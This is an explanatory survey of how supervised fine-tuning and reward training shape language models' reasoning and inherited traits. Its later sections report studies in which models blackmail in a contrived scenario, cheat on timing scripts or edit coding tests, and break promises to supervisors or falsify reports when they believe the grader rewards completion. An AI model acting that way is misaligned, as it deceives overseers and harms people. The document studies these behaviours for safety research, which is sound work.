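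In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026), researchers pretrained a model from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what its pretraining contained. After training with only a right-or-wrong score for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the original pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. SFT on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

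Skills don't always combine this readily. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, reward training often raised accuracy on separate skills above 69%, but the models usually failed when a problem needed both skills together. Accuracy stayed near 0% on problems that required a new kind of strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for writing programs that simulate moving objects. Success on unseen combinations rose from nearly 0% to 60–70%, though models still failed on qualitatively new kinds of motion. Its explanation is that a program can combine two modules without much change to either, whereas a mathematical proof may need a new step to connect two ideas.

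Reward training may also fail if the model has never seen skills combined. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of small algebra problems, using each result in the next. When its SFT data included chains of two problems, reward training extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the SFT data had no chains, reward training brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

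### When every attempt fails

A few examples may matter so much because reward training learns very slowly when successes are rare. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and suppose for simplicity that a single logit controls it. Reward training maximizes the average reward, whose slope with respect to that logit is q(1 − q). SFT on a successful answer maximizes log q, whose slope is 1 − q. When q is one half, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.5. When q is one in a million, the slope is about one in a million for reward training and almost 1 for SFT. A demonstration can therefore teach an answer that the model would almost never find by itself, whereas reward training can't reinforce that answer until an attempt produces it.

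GRPO has the same limitation in practice. It scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If every attempt scores 0, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0 (a small constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero), so the problem contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will fail eight attempts in a row 92% of the time.

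In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed a training schedule around this problem. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They then picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve, and had a teacher write solutions to them. After a little SFT on these solutions, they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this for three rounds, measuring the model's limits again in each one.

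Across five models and three mathematics tests, a pipeline combining reward training with a teacher's demonstrations raised average pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, by 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that a pipeline with reward training can extend what a model solves in that many attempts, but not that rewards did so alone, because the demonstrations may have supplied the missing methods. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which prolonged, carefully controlled reward training extended a model's limits. Such gains are plausible even without a teacher, since a model that becomes reliable on moderately hard problems may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then reinforce those solutions.

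### What a model can reach in practice

Because the answer depends so much on the number of attempts, Li and Liu (2026) try to restate the question in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a realistic budget for sampling, search and training. Without the budget, the set would include almost everything, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. They count post-training as elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

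On this definition, both SFT and reward training can do either. Li and Liu show this with the formula for the ideal result of preference tuning, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to ref × exp(r/β). If D is the distribution of the demonstrations, SFT acts as if the reward were

r = β log(D / ref)

because ref × exp(log(D/ref)) is just D. Both methods therefore reweight the base model's answers, and they differ in where the signal comes from. Suppose the base model would write a certain answer once in a million attempts and half the demonstrations contain it. The implied reward is then about 13β, and the answer gets it whether or not the model ever writes that answer itself.

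Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

- The model already behaves as desired most of the time, and either method can make it more consistent.
- Good answers are rare but turn up with repeated sampling. Reward training can make them common, and so could SFT on the successful samples.
- Success requires a long series of unlikely steps. Scoring final answers is then not enough, and the model may need search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.
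- The behaviour is out of reach altogether, and the model needs new information.

The framework explains why comparisons of SFT and reward training so often disagree. SFT uses the same loss for ordinary human demonstrations, a stronger model's reasoning and a model's own best answers, but these contain different information. However, Li and Liu offer no single way to measure accessible support, and a behaviour can move in or out of it when the budget changes. Their proposal clarifies the question but doesn't settle how much new behaviour actual training creates.

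### Predicting what reward training can do

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) turns a similar idea into two measurements to make before reward training starts. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution when given many attempts. The second is how reliably it performs each component skill when told exactly which operation to carry out. The component score is that of the weakest skill, because one weak skill can ruin a solution.

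If both measurements are high, Qu expects reward training to amplify what the model can already do, mainly raising pass@1. If the model has the skills but rarely produces a full solution, it has trouble combining them. If a component skill is missing, the model probably needs to learn it through mid-training, SFT or distillation before rewards can help.

Qu tested this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G.

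Before reward training, some copies of the model learned only F, while others learned both operations separately. Some copies of each kind then trained on 100 or 300 demonstrations of combined problems. All copies had the same reward training, in which an attempt succeeded only if every intermediate result was right. The table shows the percent pass@1 on new problems before and after reward training.

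| SFT before reward training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

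Two of the three models could perform both operations almost perfectly, yet reward training taught them nothing about combining the two. After a hundred demonstrations, reward training did improve this skill. It raised pass@64 as well as pass@1. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 300 combinations, pass@64 rose from 53.3% to 97.1%, so the model could solve more of the problems within 64 attempts.

Gemma seems to be an exception, since it improved without any demonstrations of combinations. Qu found that before reward training began, it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough for it to start improving. Early successes might also explain why Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions while the one in *Select and Improve* did not, although nobody has checked this directly.

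The second measurement was less useful. Models that had seen G only inside combined problems scored almost zero when tested on it alone, yet they used it correctly in some full solutions and improved when trained with rewards. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that testing component skills adds anything to counting complete solutions. The models and the task are also very simple, and real mathematics problems don't divide so neatly into operations.

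### Why a higher SFT score can be a worse start

SFT therefore serves a different purpose before reward training than it does as the final stage. The model needs to write answers that the checker can parse, as the failures in Chu and colleagues' card game showed, and to get enough of them right for rewards to reinforce. It may also need to be in the habit of checking its work, backtracking and setting subgoals. Qu cites Gandhi and colleagues (2025), who found that models without these habits improved less under reward training, and that further pretraining on text rich in such behaviour helped.

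A high benchmark score after SFT doesn't guarantee a high score after training with rewards. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with rewards, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For one set of Llama 3 models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

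Some choices in SFT raised the score at that stage but lowered the score after reward training. Eight passes through the same demonstrations gave better scores than two before reward training, but visibly worse scores after it. Training on only the shortest demonstrations had a similar effect, perhaps because they resembled what the model already wrote and taught it little about harder problems. With Qwen3-4B, SFT greatly improved the score, but the score after reward training fell as the number of passes increased. Ren and colleagues had found that eight passes through long solutions improved transfer, but they did not train their models with rewards afterwards.

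A model with a lower pass@1 can be a better starting point for reward training. In an example with made-up numbers, one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 is 50%. It learns nothing from GRPO, because all its attempts at any one problem get the same score. Another model solves each problem on 30% of attempts. With eight attempts per problem, 94% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO can learn from them. Too much SFT could push a model towards the first pattern by making it repeat the same approach every time.

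SFT may even remove an advantage the base model had. Qu cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2026) in which reward training applied directly to checkpoints from partway through pretraining improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k. In the same experiments, SFT followed by reward training mostly made the model's answers more concentrated.

Less SFT is not always better. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, training twice on half the demonstrations gave better results than training once on all of them, both before and after reward training. They recommend judging an SFT model by its pass@k at large k and its loss on held-out solutions, which tends to rise sharply when the model has trained too long on the same examples. These measures predicted the final result better than the ordinary SFT score did, in some cases doubling the share of variation explained.

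## Traits a model picks up from whoever wrote its demonstrations

A demonstration shows its author's habits as well as a solution. One author may refuse any request that sounds dangerous, while another may agree with whatever the user believes. Supervised fine-tuning makes the whole answer more probable, so a model may copy such habits along with the skill its developers wanted. Later training could overwrite these habits, since developers can then reward good conduct and penalise bad.

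### Gemini without its later training

In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google tested how much the later stages matter by leaving them out. The team took the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them SFT on Google's own mixture of demonstrations, and compared them with the production versions. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that the SFT-only and production models had remarkably similar scores on all the tests, which included:

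- **Dilemmas:** a model judge recorded how often each model made the wrong decision, and how often it seemed aware that it was in a test.
- **Refusals:** the team counted refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- **Reward hacking:** each model had to speed up an algorithm, and the judge recorded whether it cheated on the timing script that measured its speed.
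- **User logs:** the judge looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

The team had expected a different result. They don't extend the claim to other model families, and they warn that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

They also credit the combination of pretraining and SFT, because the comparison doesn't separate the two. In the user logs, many of the judge's positive findings were probably false alarms. If both models set off false alarms at a similar rate, a small real difference would be hard to see. Readers of the post also objected that Google's later safety training may be weak and that the tests may miss whatever changes reward training makes.

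### The same prompts with different teachers

If SFT sets a model's conduct, developers should be able to improve it by removing bad examples from the SFT data. In practice this works surprisingly poorly, according to Google DeepMind's follow-up of 14 June, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* To find out why, the team studied three traits that the SFT-only Gemini models had and some other models lacked:

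- **Date confusion:** when asked to summarise documents from 2026, the model doubts that it is really 2026.
- **Blackmail:** in a highly contrived scenario, the model blackmails someone when it gets the chance.
- **Negative emotion:** when a user keeps telling the model that it is wrong, it expresses distress, which a judge rates from 0 to 10.

The team picked 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo 3's SFT data and assembled four sets of answers to them. The first set was the answers Olmo 3 had trained on, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote the other two. The team then trained a separate copy of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.

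Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not in the others. All the copies had the same pretraining and prompts, so the difference must have come from the answers. But the copies showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

The copy trained on Olmo's answers was the least likely to resort to blackmail when it noticed the opportunity, so the fact that it noticed slightly less often doesn't fully explain why it blackmailed less.

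Negative emotion, by contrast, hardly depended on which model had written the answers. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's SFT prompts to Olmo's.

These results make it harder to conclude that SFT matters more than reward training. The team notes that once a teacher model has a behaviour, perhaps from reward training, passing it on is easier. A trait in an SFT-only model may therefore have started in the reward training of the model that wrote its demonstrations.

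### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The team then looked for the prompts responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. They trained new copies of Gemini 3 Flash on different combinations of answers, and the outcome was the same for both traits.

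| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | Absent |

Replacing Gemini's answers to 5–7% of the prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A replacement answer shows the model a different behaviour, such as summarising a document from 2026 without questioning the date. Deletion leaves no direct examples of how to act in that situation, so the model generalises from the remaining answers, which Gemini also wrote.

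Blackmail was easier to transfer than date confusion. The team selected 89 safety-dataset prompts that at least one of the two models had refused. Training the student on Gemini's answers to these prompts and Olmo's answers to all the others increased blackmail, although the 89 prompts made up less than 1% of the data. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with role-play, and that the student learns this tendency.

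### Mild traces and gaps in the prompts

The team considered several reasons why a trait might survive filtering. The simplest is that the filter misses mild examples. An answer might contain slight wariness about a date without open doubt, and training on many such answers could lead the model to doubt dates openly in the test. This fits the team's finding that date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share when they mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. But the team couldn't tell whether the trait survived because of mild examples or something less direct.

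*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure with software agents. A keyword filter removed signs of the teacher's preference for destructive actions from 1,200 training examples. A language model then checked the rest and removed one more. Average transfer to students rose from 35.5% to 41.8% after this second check. The increase is probably noise, since one student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% with only that one example removed.

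A trait might also survive because the prompts never cover the situation that brings it out, so the model falls back on pretraining. This may partly explain negative emotion, which depended on the prompts rather than the teacher. Pretraining seems to contribute too, since an Olmo base model trained on Olmo's data expressed less negative emotion than the Gemini base model trained on the same data. But the team couldn't rule out that Gemini's own SFT data contains frustrated answers that Olmo's prompts don't provoke. Neither gaps in the prompts nor pretraining alone can explain the other two traits, because changing the answers was enough to remove them.

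### Subliminal learning

A stranger possibility is that the trait passes through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
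2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a teacher model's traits can also pass to a student model through faithful paraphrases of text unrelated to those traits. Student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often after training on the output of a teacher that preferred owls.

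Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain most of the effect by a single direction in the model's activations. They calculated how the instruction shifts the teacher's activations, and how fine-tuning shifts the student's:

teacher shift = average of [h(prompt with trait instruction) − h(prompt with neutral instruction)]

student shift = average of [h(prompt, after fine-tuning) − h(prompt, before fine-tuning)]

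Here h is the list of activations at a given layer, and both student measurements use the neutral instruction. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. Undoing the student's shift along its own direction removed more than half of the preference it had picked up, and adding that shift to the original model produced much of the preference without any fine-tuning.

The shift affects the number lists a model writes as well as what it says about animals, so a student that learns to predict the lists also learns the preference. The effect on numbers is specific to each model, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between unrelated models. When Blank and colleagues applied shifts taken from OLMo to OLMo itself, the model became worse at predicting number lists written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

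This makes subliminal learning an unlikely cause of the Gemini results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different random weights. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the effect can also occur between models that behave alike, and these two might be similar enough.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA to train a Qwen model on lists from a wolf-loving teacher. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training, and in 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they removed the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 student's rate fell to 12.9%. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues got reliable results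 from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them.

### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a broader explanation. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. To predict what a demonstration will teach, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the demonstrated answer to the prompt.

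Training a model to insert security flaws into code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. One explanation is that the model picks up the traits of the kind of person who would write its demonstrations, and someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same answers only show someone following instructions, and the broader misconduct doesn't appear.

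Probability theory shows how this could account for the failed filtering. Suppose training compares two characters, A, who doubts the date, and B, who doesn't. Each answer multiplies the odds:

odds of A after training = odds before × product of [P(answer | A) / P(answer | B)]

Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and each of Gemini's ordinary answers is 1% more probable from A. If developers delete the 734 answers that mention dates, the other 9,266 still make the odds about 10⁴⁰ to 1 in favour of A. Now suppose developers instead replace those 734 with answers that handle dates normally, which makes each one 20% more probable from B. The odds become about 10¹⁸ to 1 in favour of B. This matches the experiment, in which deleting the answers failed and replacing them worked.

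But if training switched the model between two complete characters, all of Gemini's traits should change together. In the experiments, replacing the answers that involved role-play removed blackmail but reduced date confusion no more than expected from the smaller share of Gemini answers. Negative emotion didn't depend on the teacher. The Google team therefore doubts that a single "Gemini-ness" variable controls the traits. A more flexible version, in which training adjusts each trait of a character separately, fits better but is harder to test, because it is consistent with almost any combination of traits. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their model explains assistants' behavior.

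### Values in other model families

Experiments with open models also show that SFT changes a model's behavior quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two public datasets, then asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. That share nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. Alpaca, a dataset of generated tasks, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's effect to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse or stay neutral, which would make neutrality another trait inherited from a teacher.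 But the datasets also have different prompts, so this comparison is less controlled than Google's.

Preference tuning on standard datasets then rarely changed these values, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same ones. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs in which the two answers expressed different values, preference tuning did change the model's stance, though how much depended on the algorithm.

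Olmo 3's developers published every stage of its training, so researchers can check how values change across a complete pipeline. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values became stronger in SFT and weaker in DPO. The longer write-up, *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, explains the method. Each of 43,960 queries sets two values from a list of 265 against each other. A judge scores how strongly Olmo's answer favours each value, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks the values from these scores.

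The ranking changed most during DPO and the SFT stage that turned Olmo into an assistant, and least during reward training. Olmo's reward training used only tasks with checkable answers, which may be why it had so little effect on values. These results support the claim that SFT matters a lot, but not the claim that later stages leave conduct unchanged.

Much of the apparent change in values may be a change in how often Olmo refuses. For many safety values, a refusal scores highest, and Sun and colleagues attribute most of the change during DPO to Olmo refusing less.

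SFT also affected what the model could learn from later comparisons between answers. In one experiment, researchers trained the SFT model on pairs in which the chosen answer was safer than the rejected one, but the model became less safe. The chosen answers were still much less safe than the model's own. In another, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a sample of Olmo's DPO data. The swapped data made the model's values safer by more than the original data had made them less safe, so reinforcing what SFT had taught was apparently easier than reversing it.

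The write-up also helps explain why filtering is hard. Its methods predicted changes in a model's values from the training data alone, and predictions from a random 1% of a dataset were similar to those from the whole dataset. This suggests the values were spread thinly through the data rather than concentrated in a few bad examples.

### What reward training changes

The best evidence that reward training changes how a model behaves comes from a test of why models behave well. A model that aims to be honest and a model that aims to please the grader behave identically when the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

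Researchers took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, not how any model behaved.

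Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish their coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The gap is the difference in log-odds between the two conditions, where the log-odds of a rate p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

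Later checkpoints might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of coding style and set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. Those gaps changed comparatively little during training, while the gaps in favour of the grader grew.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, but a before-and-after comparison on other models is consistent with them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded gpt-oss-120b for passing coding tests until it learned to edit the tests. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the model's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's shift only from 2 to 15 points.

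These findings are compatible with the Gemini comparison because Google measured how models behaved in fixed tests, and a model's reasons could change without changing its scores. Google's production models might therefore respond more strongly to beliefs about a grader than its SFT-only models do. Running Højmark and colleagues' test on both would show whether they do.

### More than a format

This evidence doesn't fit the narrow claim that SFT teaches only format. Blackmail and doubting the date aren't matters of layout or tone, and both depended on who had written the demonstrations. The evidence fits the broader elicitation view better, because a base model may already be able to write as a blackmailer, and SFT may determine when it does. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for this view, including a direction in the activations that represents the Assistant's character and already exists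 in base models.

Even a trait that looks like style, such as how long a model reasons, can affect the quality of its answers. *Learning to Learn from Context* found that students reasoned for about as long as their teachers did, and that the strongest teacher produced the weakest student. In one test, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who had installed video doorbells before, and a user wrote that they had lost a screw. The strongest teacher's student reasoned for only 155 tokens, then gave practical advice without drawing on the neighbour's own experience.

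SFT can also teach a model whose wishes to follow. To validate their test, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-120b on demonstrations of pleasing the grader in tasks where workspace documents stated what each party wanted. They then taught it about new preferences through separate documents, as they had with o3. When the grader and users wanted opposite coding styles, swapping their preferences shifted the copy's choices by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. The original model already leaned towards the grader, which explains part of this effect. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so few demonstrations taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences, but the copy still acted on wishes its prompt never mentioned.
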